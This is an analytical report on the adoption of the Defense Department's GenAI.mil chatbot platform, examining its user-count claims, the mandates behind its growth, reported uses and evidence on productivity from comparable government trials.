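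The claim of "hundreds of thousands" of agents on 1 May was probably premature. After the first week's rush, users added about 16,000 agents a week until mid-April. At that pace, the total would have been about 140,000 on 1 May and 260,000 on 23 June, so the description was reasonable by June. The total would have reached half a million in early October, which makes the Google-sponsored figure believable as a count of agents ever made. Marcuse's figure of 100,000 in August was almost certainly out of date.

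The best evidence on whether people use the agents comes from an unnamed official who spoke to Breaking Defense in April. The official said users had run more than 1.1 million agent sessions since the launch and were averaging about 180,000 a week. Even if each session came from a different person, no more than 14% of the site's 1.3 million users at the time used an agent in an average week. The true share was probably well below that, since one person could run several sessions.

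The 103,000 agents had 180,000 sessions a week, an average of fewer than two each. The article notes that a popular agent may account for thousands of sessions a week, so many others must have gone unused. Early interest may also have been fading. The official gave the total less than five weeks after the launch, so the average up to then was at least 220,000 sessions a week, more than the 180,000 the official called current. The half-million figure came with no session count, so the number of agents may have grown fivefold since April without a similar rise in their use.

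## Earlier military chatbots and the order to use GenAI.mil

Officials measure GenAI.mil's growth from a baseline of 80,000 people already using generative AI in the department. That baseline is misleading, because about 700,000 people had used a single earlier tool, the Air Force's NIPRGPT, by the end of 2025. GenAI.mil still spread much faster than NIPRGPT, but it had help that NIPRGPT lacked, including an instruction from the defense secretary to the whole workforce, orders from the services and the closure of some competing tools. Such measures can raise a user count whether or not people find the site useful, although they seem less likely to make people use it every day.

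### The tools before GenAI.mil

The department began studying generative AI in an organized way in August 2023, when it set up Task Force Lima inside CDAO. The task force looked at possible uses and risks but did not give the workforce a chatbot, so the services built or bought their own.

NIPRGPT had the largest reported audience. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and the Air Force's chief information officer opened it in June 2024 and named it after NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. Users logged in with a Common Access Card, the department's standard identity card. Neither they nor their units paid extra, according to AFRL's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*. The Air Force built it for Air Force and Space Force personnel, but members of the other services could use it too.

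AFRL never expected to keep NIPRGPT. Five months after the launch, Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, called it "at its heart, a research experiment" in DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*. She hoped that commercial tools would overtake it and that its users could then switch to them without a learning curve. Users mainly summarized and drafted documents and got help with code. When people asked for more features or their own copy, her team pointed them to commercial products. The laboratory was also short of computing power. GenAI.mil is roughly the successor Bullock had in mind, and when it opened, hundreds of thousands of people in its workforce had already used a similar tool.

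The Army had two tools of its own. Its Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began prototyping CamoGPT in 2024 with a team of three service members and five contractors, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*. CamoGPT drew on Army doctrine and training material. Thousands of people reportedly used it every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026), and Marines could also use it.

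The second was the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which the contractor Ask Sage has run since May 2025. (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind these chatbots.) It offers models from many developers under a five-year contract worth up to $49 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it grew from almost no users to about 19,000 in roughly its first month, and that CDAO then paid another $10 million to extend it to key Pentagon offices and the combatant commands, which direct military operations. Some of that early growth may have come from a 30-day free trial. After the trial, users had to ask their organizations for one of a limited number of tokens to buy a subscription, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*.

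The department already had several chatbots, but access was uneven. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over concerns about cybersecurity and data governance. Soldiers who relied on it would have had to switch tools, while airmen could keep using it.

### What the figure of 80,000 counts

Emil Michael and James Mazol both give 80,000 as the starting number of users, but for different dates. Michael told the Hudson Institute audience in June that the department had 80,000 users in December 2025. In September, according to Harper, Mazol said roughly 80,000 people "were using generative AI" when the second Trump administration came in, in January 2025.

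The number of people who had ever tried generative AI at work cannot have been 80,000 at either date. By mid-September 2024, AFRL had already counted more than 80,000 airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) who had tried NIPRGPT, according to Military Times' *Air Force’s ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* (2024). By December 2025, an Air Force spokesperson put the total at 700,000 people across the whole department, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

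Officials most likely kept using AFRL's figure from September 2024. The numbers match, and Mazol's next sentence was about "homebrew" models that AFRL and others had developed. If so, the starting figure covers only the people in one military department who tried one chatbot in its first three months. There seems to be no public count for January 2025, when Trump took office, but NIPRGPT's total would have been about 250,000 if it rose steadily between the two known figures.

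Alternatively, 80,000 could be an estimate of regular users, which would fit Mazol's "were using". That would have been about 11% of everyone who had tried NIPRGPT by December 2025, a believable share for an experimental tool. If so, officials should compare it with GenAI.mil's regular users, but they have compared it with everyone who has ever used the site.

The growth claimed depends heavily on this choice.

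| Starting figure | Later figure | Growth | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.5 million | 19-fold | Michael's comparison in June |
| 80,000 | 1.7 million | 21-fold | Mazol's comparison in September |
| 80,000 | 500,000 | 6-fold | Both figures count regular users |
| 700,000 | 1.7 million | 2.4-fold | Both figures count everyone who ever used the tool |

Michael's figures give exactly the 1,775% increase in the headline of Rogelberg's article. The 2.4-fold increase is a better measure of how far GenAI.mil extended AI's reach in the department, because it compares two cumulative figures. It may still be slightly too high, since some people had used CamoGPT or Ask Sage but never NIPRGPT. The sixfold increase is unreliable because it rests on Mazol's loose estimate of half a million power users and on a guess about what the 80,000 were doing, though it would otherwise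 be the most interesting of the four.

GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users still represent a large increase, at 2.4 times NIPRGPT's 700,000, and the growth was faster. NIPRGPT gained about 1,300 users a day over its eighteen months, while GenAI.mil gained about 8,400 a day up to the end of June 2026. GenAI.mil probably passed NIPRGPT's final total in its first month. Even if all 700,000 NIPRGPT users switched to GenAI.mil, at least a million of its users had never used NIPRGPT.

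The date of the 80,000 figure also affects who gets credit for the growth in use. If it is an old NIPRGPT total, the number of people who had tried generative AI at work grew almost ninefold before GenAI.mil opened, on a chatbot that dates from the Biden administration. Michael's version leaves out that growth. Constantin gave 80,000 as GenAI.mil's own user count at launch, before the department "deployed" Gemini, but the site already had Gemini when it opened.

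### Hegseth's instruction

According to Joshua Marcuse, the Google director who wrote about the site for CNAS, it opened 54 days after the launch order, which would date the order to mid-October 2025. Pete Hegseth announced the site to the whole workforce on 9 December in a memorandum also sent by email.

The order's main instruction was for "every member of the department to log in, learn it" and start using it at work immediately, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). Hegseth added that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day", a military term for a unit's regular cycle of meetings, reports and other tasks. Pop-ups on Pentagon computers and posters around the building also invited people to use the site.

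Whether this was an order depends partly on wording. DefenseScoop called it a mandate for practically all employees. Neither Lopez nor Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, mentions a deadline, a penalty or any check on who had complied. But people in a military organization don't usually treat a defense secretary's expectations as optional. Anyone who wanted to comply with minimal effort could log in once and would count as a user from then on.

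Guo and Gil, who interviewed Michael for a podcast in January, say the site gained more than a million users in its first 30 days. That is more than half of the users it had gained by the end of June, and they arrived before any of the services had issued its own order. But Hegseth's instruction and the site appeared on the same day, so the timing can't show how many people came because he told them to and how many came because they finally had a good chatbot at work.

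### The AI strategy and its usage targets

Hegseth followed the launch with an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) names GenAI.mil as one of seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, a fast schedule and monthly progress reports. Most of the others concern combat or intelligence. GenAI.mil is meant to give leading AI models to three million people "at all classification levels".

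In the strategy, Hegseth told the department to manage "adoption rates as decisive variables" and directed CDAO to create measures of how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Officials are to rely mainly on those measures when deciding which tools to fund and which to retire. Hegseth also gave CDAO 30 days to define measures of deployment speed for the seven projects, according to Lopez. The resulting monthly reports go to the deputy secretary and Michael, and may well contain better user data than anything the department has made public.

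Paying for the tools people use is sensible, and probably better than paying for whichever tool has the best-connected sponsor. But CDAO both runs GenAI.mil and designs the measures that will help decide its funding, so it has a reason to prefer measures on which the site does well. The rule also works only if the measure counts people who keep using a tool, and the cumulative total that officials usually cite in public does not.

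Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. He also told CDAO to arrange with suppliers for new models to reach the department within 30 days of their public release. Better models give people a reason to use the site besides being ordered to. Google met the 30-day standard on 19 May, when Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the department and the public on the same day, according to Marcuse.

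### What each service ordered

The services' decisions came within about two weeks of each other in late January, and they were not equally strict.

The Marine Corps acted first. Its *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), signed on 21 January, named GenAI.mil as the service's standard platform and said all "duplicative, general-purpose" use would move there. Any command that wants to build or buy a separate generative AI tool now needs approval from the deputy commandant for information, but Marines may keep using CamoGPT and other approved systems for their intended purposes.

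The Air Force and Space Force adopted the site about a week later. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced on X that the two services were "phasing out legacy AI systems", including NIPRGPT, as Perez reported for the news site MeriTalk.

The Navy went furthest. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes a memorandum of 28 January that made GenAI.mil the required platform for the Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps. All commands had until 30 April to move to it and 15 days to report every generative AI tool they had or planned. Within 45 days, the Navy would contact the owners of those tools about starting to consolidate them.

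As Edwards describes it, the Navy's memorandum mandates GenAI.mil for people who use generative AI, but does not require anyone else to start using it. An order like this moves people from other tools to GenAI.mil, so it can raise the site's user count without raising the number of people in the Navy who use AI.

The Navy's technology leaders also encouraged AI use in a second memorandum, issued in early spring. It asked staff to record the time they saved with AI and announced a contest for the individuals with the largest measurable savings, according to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy*. The contest gives people a reason to find real uses for AI, but also a reason to overestimate how long a task used to take.

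The Army kept its older tools. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop in January that the Ask Sage workspace offered more than 23 models and that CamoGPT was again a research project, which the Army uses to test agents. By then, GenAI.mil was available to the whole Army, which was also promoting it. Soldiers could choose among the tools their units would pay for.

The Navy's deadline may have affected the total, because GenAI.mil's growth sped up in the spring about a week before it. But most people responding to a deadline should join before it passes, and the site was still adding nearly 6,000 users a day in May and June. The new version of Gemini and the spread of agents are at least as likely to have caused that later growth.

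Some of the first orders also limited what people could do with the site. Although the department had cleared GenAI.mil for CUI, the Navy and Marine Corps barred personally identifiable information and health information in January. A Marine clerk could use the site to rewrite a leave policy but not to process a named person's leave request. The Marine Corps has since relaxed the rule, and the Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* now allows 36 categories of personal information, though still no health information. Much of the department's office work involves personal details, so the change could raise regular use more than another order would.

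### Closing NIPRGPT and GAMECHANGER

The Air Force had planned to retire NIPRGPT in 2026, but after GenAI.mil opened, it brought the date forward to 31 December 2025, when its contract ended, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Users had about three weeks to move their work to GenAI.mil or another approved system. Their files would not transfer automatically, they would lose their chat histories, and the Air Force gave them no export tool. The office behind the decision conceded that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need".

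The closure pushed an unknown number of people toward the new site. If all 700,000 had moved by early February, they would have made up 64% of GenAI.mil's 1.1 million users at the time. The true share was surely much lower, since someone who had tried NIPRGPT once in 2024 had no work there to move. If only 80,000 people were using generative AI regularly in December, which is one reading of Michael's figure, the closure displaced at most 80,000 regular users. That would be about 7% of GenAI.mil's total and would explain very little of its early growth.

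In June 2026 CDAO did something similar with GAMECHANGER, the department's policy search tool, which closed before its replacement was finished. CDAO first said users would be able to search policies through GenAI.mil from 26 June, the day the old application closed. Three days later, it described the replacement as beta access, with the full version expected later in the summer.

Cameron Stanley gave three reasons for the move. GenAI.mil was open to all employees, so the search tool would be easier to reach. Users would also be more likely to see notices about changes to the program, and the move would "help promote its expansion to new customers". An employee who only wants to look up a travel regulation now has to go to GenAI.mil and will presumably count as one of its users. CDAO did not say how many people used GAMECHANGER, so the effect on the total is unknown. The move can't have contributed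 to the growth in the spring, because the old application closed only at the end of June.

### Whether the growth shows demand

Michael attributed the growth to unmet demand for AI at work. He told the Hudson Institute audience that staff were already using it in their private lives, but "it just wasn't available at work". Before GenAI.mil, he said, it was unclear what the rules were or where to go for AI.

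He gave no figures for use at home, but the use of earlier tools supports his point about demand. About 700,000 people tried NIPRGPT without any instruction from the defense secretary, though its makers called it an experiment. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Air Force leaders had opened it partly to keep troops from putting sensitive data into unauthorized chatbots. The leaders evidently thought people would use AI with or without permission. CamoGPT also spread while it was still experimental, which an Army spokesperson attributed to the lack of an official platform.

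The same tools contradict Michael's claim that AI wasn't available. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform* quotes the Marine Corps' AI lead, Captain Christopher Clark, as saying there had been "no enterprise solution" for Marines before GenAI.mil. Yet the U.S. Marine Corps' *Calling Message for Convening of a United States Marine Corps* workshop cites an October 2024 notice that told Marines which language models they could use on the unclassified and secret networks. The two statements are compatible because Marines had permission to use other services' chatbots but had no standard one that they could count on keeping. Michael would have been more accurate if he had said that AI at work was hard to find and might disappear.

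The opposing view is that many people logged in because Hegseth told them to. A million users in a month, followed by much slower growth, is what one would expect if people were obeying an instruction, but also if they had been waiting for a good chatbot. People who only wanted to comply would have tried a prompt or two and left, so the share of December's users who were still active in March would be strong evidence for one explanation or the other. The department has not published that figure.

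Mazol's estimate of half a million power users is the best evidence for Michael's side. One login is enough to comply with an instruction, and there is no sign that the department checks whether individuals use the site every day. If even half of Mazol's estimate is right, 250,000 people keep returning to GenAI.mil, most of them probably because it helps with their work. Their return suggests that they would rather have GenAI.mil than work without AI, but it doesn't show that they prefer it to the older tools, since the Air Force has closed NIPRGPT and the Navy has told its commands to move to GenAI.mil.

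CDAO also created the GenAI.mil Task Force, which sends technical experts into military units to help them fit AI into their work. Two captains lead it, Ryan Hetrick of the Army and Anthony McHugh of the Air Force, and the units it has helped include the 82nd Airborne Division, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. Staff would have had less need for the task force if they had lacked only access, since they can learn to draft an email with a chatbot at home but can't practice a division's planning process there.

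By Mazol's figures, about 1.2 million people have used GenAI.mil but don't use it almost daily. Some of them surely find it useful now and then. Curiosity and an instruction from Hegseth would be enough to explain why the rest logged in.

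## What users and officials report doing with it

Supporters and critics of GenAI.mil describe much the same use, drafting and summarizing military office paperwork, but they disagree about how good the results are. The largest claims of saved time come from senior officials in the organization that runs the site, who have not said how the savings were measured.

### Users' accounts from the first weeks

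The most candid accounts come from interviews with service members, officials and industry experts for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, conducted in December 2025, a little over a week after the launch. Most interviewees asked for anonymity because they lacked permission to speak and feared retaliation. Readers can't check their stories, but they had little reason to flatter GenAI.mil.

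An infantry corporal who had previously used only commercial chatbots was among the keenest users. He used GenAI.mil to write his company's standard operating procedures, or instructions for routine tasks. He drafted an outline, listed the content he wanted and told the model what the procedures had to achieve. The drafts covered points he hadn't considered, and he said he had received "a lot of kudos" for them. He warned that users must proofread and check whatever the model writes. His account is good evidence that a chatbot can help with such a document, because he was describing his own work and others in his unit had evidently seen it. Soldiers would have to follow the procedures for a while before it became clear whether they were sound.

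A military reservist had more mixed results using the site to help produce 60-day training plans. He said the plans were fine but lacked doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop", meaning generic, low-quality text. Doctrinal terms are words that military manuals define precisely. In Army doctrine, for example, seizing a place and securing it are different tasks, so a plan in ordinary English can leave a unit unsure what to practice. A general-purpose model tends to write ordinary English unless the user supplies the manual or asks for its vocabulary. The reservist still expected the site to save him time eventually.

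People who knew the department's earlier chatbots disagreed about whether GenAI.mil was an improvement. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the better models the department had supplied, "if not the best", and said its answers read more like natural language. A defense official said people were "furious" that the site could do less than NIPRGPT, the Air Force chatbot that was about to close. That official also thought the Army's older tools were more secure and had more applications. Someone with such detailed knowledge of the older tools may have helped to run them, and so may favor them. The complaint dates from the site's first weeks, before Google added the tool for building agents and the department added two more chatbots.

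A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit decided not to use the site until the department told people how to use it and in which workflows. He objected that the department had "literally shoved" it at the workforce without addressing anyone's concerns. Pete Hegseth had instructed the whole workforce to use the site, but the leader said, "I don't feel forced to use it."

DefenseScoop also heard of people using GenAI.mil for award packages, emails, memorandums, performance reviews and written orders. Some had already been using public chatbots for these tasks. They were already saving time, so their main gain from GenAI.mil is being able to work with sensitive unclassified material on an approved system. Comparing their work before and after December 2025 would show little change, even if AI helps them a great deal.

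Several people questioned whether troops should use the site to write the risk assessment for a rifle range or the weather analysis for a drone flight, and asked who would be to blame if an error in one of these hurt someone. Others feared that troops would no longer learn to write such documents themselves. The corporal, though enthusiastic, said he did not want his officers to let AI make their decisions, because their judgment would help get him home in wartime.

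### Training since the launch

The defense official who preferred the older tools also said the department had provided "no training whatsoever". That was not literally true, because the site offered free training when it opened. But the Air Force leader wanted instructions for particular jobs, which a general introduction to chatbots would not have given him.

The department has trained many more people since then. Engadget put the number at 26,000 for early March, and Cameron Stanley told a House subcommittee on 14 May that it was over 30,000. On 12 June Emil Michael put it at 50,000. Press accounts said these people had signed up, but in the Hudson Institute's transcript Michael says that they also "went through an hour-long training thing with Google" and that others were still waiting for a place.

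The fifty thousand people Google had trained were about 3% of the 1.5 million who had used the site by then. The number trained had grown by about 1,800 a week since early March, and at that rate Google would need more than fifteen years to train the rest. The waiting list suggests that training is limited by a lack of places rather than a lack of interest.

Some units teach their own people, so the official count understates how many have had some instruction. The 20th Fighter Wing at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina has a Viper AI Task Force whose members teach airmen what generative AI can and can't do, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Accelerating Change*. The department's GenAI.mil Task Force comes closer to what the Air Force leader asked for, because its experts work inside a unit on that unit's tasks. But it began as a 180-day pilot, according to *Pentagon Establishes Task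 Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026), and a small team can visit only a few units in that time.

### Reports to Congress

At the same June event, Michael spoke as if he were a typical employee who had to write an annual report for Congress. He described loading "all the papers" onto the site and getting a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He did not name a specific report, office or employee.

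Michael oversees the office that runs GenAI.mil, so he could have seen real cases, and he said the department does case studies of how people use it. But he did not cite one for these numbers, and they sound like an illustration. Some coverage presented them as more definite. Fortune (2026) wrote that, according to Michael, AI had cut the time needed to produce these reports "exponentially".

Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's organization, had given a more specific example in April. He said a team that owed Congress a report had lost people, and he told it to use GenAI.mil and do the best it could. About a week later, the team told him it had produced "the best report we've written in the past five years". DefenseScoop noted that Glassman did not identify the report.

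The team was judging its own work and reporting to a superior who had told it to use the tool. Glassman then repeated the verdict at a technology conference, where he also said that department leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. He did not say how long earlier reports had taken, whether anyone had checked the new one against its sources, or what its readers in Congress thought of it. "Best" may also have meant best written. Language models write fluently, so people judging by general impression will tend to rate their work highly even when some of the facts are wrong.

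If this was a recurring report, as "past five years" suggests, the team could have given the model earlier editions. That would make a good draft easier to produce, but it would also make outdated statements more likely to carry over. A fair test would be to give congressional staff an old edition and a new one without saying which is which, and to have someone trace a sample of facts in each to its source.

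Glassman's story shows one benefit. He was unwilling to tell Congress that there would be no report, and without AI his overstretched team would probably have produced a late or thin one. He linked the staff shortage to the Deferred Resignation Program, through which many civilian employees had left, and said the war with Iran had added to the workload. He said staff were "pressurized" to use the site. That pressure, separate from curiosity or Hegseth's instruction, could bring people back every day whether or not they liked the results.

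### How much faster drafting could help

Congress made 1,429 new requests for reports or briefings from the department in fiscal year 2020, up from 513 in fiscal year 2000, according to *DOD Should Collect More Stakeholder Input and Performance Data* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO did not count how many reports or briefings the department delivered. News coverage of Michael's claim usually describes the requests as reports, and Collins wrote that the department submitted around 1,400 reports in 2020.

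Drafting is only one stage of answering a request, so a five-hour draft would leave the other delays in place. GAO found that the department's legislative affairs office often took three to six months to identify the new requirements and assign them to the right organizations. Officials at three of those organizations said they typically disputed some of their assignments, with estimates ranging from 10% to 50%. After someone has written a report, other offices still have to review and sign it.

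GAO also found that the department had little data on how long officials spent on each step, so in 2022 it probably had no reliable average to compare with Michael's 200 hours. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to collect such data and may have a better baseline now.

If Michael's numbers held for every request, cutting 1,429 reports from 200 hours each to five would save about 279,000 hours a year, or the work of about 134 full-time employees. The offices that write the reports would notice that, but it is a tiny amount in a workforce of 3 million. The total could be very large, though, if AI can save as much time on the many other documents that the department produces from existing papers.

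### Whether Congress can rely on the reports

*Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), an Ars Technica article, objected that Congress depends on accurate reports to oversee the department, and that it is unclear how anyone reviews the ones AI has drafted. An error in these reports can do more harm than one in an office email, because a committee may rely on a wrong figure when it decides what to fund.

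In a June interview, Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute asked Michael about hallucinations. Michael replied that everything carries risk and pointed to the training and the written policies on what people may do. He compared the site to a web browser, which employees can also use in ways the department forbids. His reply addressed misuse rather than the mistakes Patt had asked about. An employee can follow every policy and still send Congress an invented number. Unlike a browser, the site also writes text that the department then sends out under its own name.

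The five hours leave little time for checking. If a report contained 200 checkable facts, an employee who spent all five hours checking them would have a minute and a half for each. Michael was speaking only of a draft, so he may have assumed that the checking would come later. If so, including that time would make the saving smaller than 97.5%.

The objection is weakened by the fact that people also make mistakes, especially when too few of them are writing to a deadline. Reports to Congress also suit a language model fairly well, because the staff have the source documents and know the subject, which makes them well placed to notice false statements. If the department kept even half of the 200 hours for checking, it would still save a lot of time and might send Congress better reports.

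Stanley made a similar but vaguer claim in his May testimony. He wrote that agents on the site were searching the U.S. Code, the collected federal laws, "to meet legislative requirements in record time". He also mentioned agents that give immediate guidance on the law of armed conflict. He did not say what the record time was or name a unit that relied on the guidance.

### What individual units report

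The best-documented unit, the 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, put three GenAI.mil agents into use on 8 April 2026, according to *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (Rodriguez, 2026). One helps staff write market research reports, which they need before they seek bids. Another helps draft performance work statements, which set out what a contractor must do, and the third reviews those statements. Other contracting offices can copy the agents' instructions and adapt them to their own templates.

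Rodriguez wrote the article for the Army command that oversees the brigade's work, and it appeared eight weeks after the agents went live. It describes the work as "faster" and of better quality but gives no figures for either. GenAI.mil offered only Gemini models in April, so the reviewing agent was probably prone to some of the same errors as the drafting agent, and a contract specialist would still have to read the result.

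According to Collins, Michael's office wrote in a LinkedIn post that members of the GenAI.mil Task Force had joined the 82nd Airborne Division and its parent headquarters, the XVIII Airborne Corps, to reduce workflows "from days to minutes". The post may describe a goal rather than a result. Collins does not say which workflows were involved or how many people now use the faster versions.

"Days" may also refer to waiting rather than work. If an officer spends two hours on a form that then sits in other people's inboxes for three days, an agent that fills it in and passes it on at once could cut the process from days to minutes while saving the officer two hours of work. Both figures are useful, but only the two hours measures the labor the agent replaced.

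Since October 2025, one of the same division's intelligence battalions has also used AI tools that are separate from GenAI.mil. The battalion made them in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control product. Leaders told DefenseScoop that the tools reduced staff work and helped the division meet its requirement to deploy anywhere in the world within 18 hours.

The chief logistics officer of the 1st Armored Division at Fort Bliss, Texas, said that using AI for first drafts of operation orders cut preparation time "by roughly five days", according to Moore (2026), in *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*. Moore doesn't give the original preparation time, so the proportion saved is unknown. The division's personnel staff also used AI to find the three most common problems in thousands of soldiers' pay records, a job that would have taken weeks by hand. The division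 may have used a tool other than GenAI.mil, since Moore, who works in its public affairs office, doesn't name the platform and the Army had kept its older chatbots.

Mike Pierce, an operations officer in the division, was more cautious than his colleagues. He said AI saved time summarizing meetings, but staff would be "irresponsible" to assume its output was accurate enough to keep soldiers safe. His warning makes the rest of the article, which is Army publicity, somewhat more believable.

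Some official material describes hoped-for uses that nobody has reported yet. *Demystifying GenAI mil for Standards Research* (2026), an August briefing from the Defense Standardization Program, describes a "visionary" procurement agent and a system that would prompt a review of military equipment standards when field data showed a problem. Parts of this may be feasible because Agent Designer already exists.

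### The Navy's attempt to measure savings

Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains. He compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. He has a point about the department as a whole, where AI may change which documents people bother to write, but that doesn't justify not timing how long a single report takes.

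In the memorandum announcing its efficiency contest, the Navy asked commands to time a routine task first without AI and then with it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*. Commands then check that the result is still good enough and enter the figures in a central Navy website. This is much better than asking people for an impression, but someone who does the same task twice will often be quicker the second time, with or without AI. Commands could correct for that by having some people start with AI and others without it.

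Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, who co-wrote the memorandum, has described a looser practice. He told AFCEA that the Navy "just asked people" who regularly saved time to write it down and then extrapolate. This could overstate the savings, because people are likely to notice and record their best weeks. For example, a sailor who saves 30 minutes on a weekly report and multiplies by 50 weeks would record 25 hours a year, but if the usual saving is ten minutes, the true total is about eight hours.

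Fanelli's example was Senior Chief Joyce Silkworth-Mallory, an aviation electronics technician who found several ways to save time in a helicopter squadron during the contest's first week. He said she "brought the numbers to prove it", but GovCIO Media & Research did not print them. Fanelli also said that the Department of the Navy uses GenAI.mil more per person than any other part of the Pentagon. The Navy department also has the strictest order to use the site, which may explain part of that lead.

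### From single cases to the whole workforce

One honest account is enough to show that someone has used GenAI.mil for a task. The corporal's story and the Fort Hood agents show that people have used it for operating procedures and contract documents, and the many mentions of award packages and memorandums leave little doubt that people use it for routine office writing. The 1st Armored Division's account is weaker evidence, because the division may have used another tool.

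None of these people can say how common their experience is. Public affairs offices look for successes, and officials repeat the best story they have heard. The December interviews may lean the other way, because people with a grievance are often most willing to talk to a reporter. If one in a hundred of half a million regular users saved eight hours a week and the rest saved nothing, the department would have 5,000 true success stories, but the average saving would be about five minutes a week.

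The department could learn much more by surveying a random sample of its users. If 400 were chosen and all answered, the share who said the site saved them time would be accurate to within about five percentage points for users as a whole. They would not have been chosen for having a good story, though they might still misjudge how much time they had saved.

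## Trials and surveys of similar tools in other workplaces

No one appears to have published a controlled trial of GenAI.mil or a survey of its users, so the best evidence on whether it leads to more or better work comes from other workplaces. Similar tools there have sped up drafting and summarizing, and sometimes improved the result. But measured time savings tend to be smaller than users estimate, and it is much less clear that whole organizations get more done. Most of the studies tested older, weaker models than those now on GenAI.mil.

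### The department's lack of measurements

An organization can run a trial by giving a new tool to some offices before others and comparing them. It can do this even if Jacob Glassman is right to doubt that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains.

Glassman told DefenseScoop that the share of personnel using the site was "an interesting indicator", but that he was more interested in the efficiencies, which is the right priority. His evidence was that he used GenAI.mil every day and couldn't recall ever regretting it. This is weak evidence even about his own work, because a user who misses an error in an answer will not regret having asked.

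*Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, projects potential productivity gains of "up to 17%" across military and civilian functions. The projection is based on civilian studies, mostly from 2023, of consultants, programmers, doctors and others, rather than on measurements of military work. It assumes that military work would respond to AI as those jobs did. In one of the studies, doctors took longer per case with AI.

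### What government employees estimate

The largest government study is the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Twelve British government organizations gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, for the last three months of 2024. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey. They estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

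The Government Digital Service calculated the 26-minute average by asking people to pick a range, taking the middle of each range and counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. That cap may have lowered the average. But the lowest choice was "none or less than 5 minutes", so an employee who lost time correcting bad answers couldn't report the loss. The trial also had no comparison group. If the 64% who didn't answer the survey saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 was about 9 minutes. The true average is probably between 9 and 26 minutes.

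The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) gives a much higher estimate from a much smaller group. In the pilot, 175 volunteers used ChatGPT over a year, and those who filled in the exit survey estimated that they saved 95 minutes a day while spending 35 minutes a day using it. That would mean they did 130 minutes of work in 35, almost four times as fast. Some tasks do go that quickly, but it is hard to believe as a daily average, especially since 48% of the participants were "sporadic" users with no regular task for it. Participants had expected to use ChatGPT for six tasks on average and reported about half as many.

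The pilot still produced some believable successes. Staff used ChatGPT to help consolidate 93 IT policies into 34, and a human resources employee built a custom version that could search 3,600 job descriptions. But one participant who asked about legal cases found the answers were "almost never correct".

Users in other trials reported similar time savings. *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), from the NC Department of State Treasurer, gives savings of 30 to 60 minutes or more a day. British government programmers reported saving 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. These studies all asked users to estimate their own savings, so they are likely to share the same errors, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

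Even the British average of 26 minutes saved a day would be hard to reach on GenAI.mil, where users sent about 2.4 prompts a week each in the site's first half-year. That saving adds up to 130 minutes over a five-day week, so each prompt would have to save nearly an hour. A daily user could plausibly save 26 minutes a day, but the average user almost certainly didn't.

### Why estimates exceed measured savings

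Surveys can overstate a tool's benefits partly because nonusers are less likely to respond. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the US government, compared a staff survey with its computer records. About 65% of employees didn't use the agency's chatbot during the study, but only 26% of survey respondents said they hadn't. Some may have misremembered, but it's more likely that nonusers ignored the survey. If each user saved 30 minutes a day, a survey with GSA's mix of respondents would show an average saving of 22 minutes, while the average for the whole staff would be 10 or 11.

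People also have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, checked such guesses in early 2025 by timing experienced programmers on projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. Emil Michael's 200-hour baseline for a report to Congress depends on the same kind of guess.

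Respondents may also give the answer they think their employer wants. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) found that about 95% of respondents thought AI would shorten a task that normally takes them a day, but it cautions that optimism and this wish to please can bias such answers. The pressure would be stronger in the military, where the defense secretary has told everyone to use the tool.

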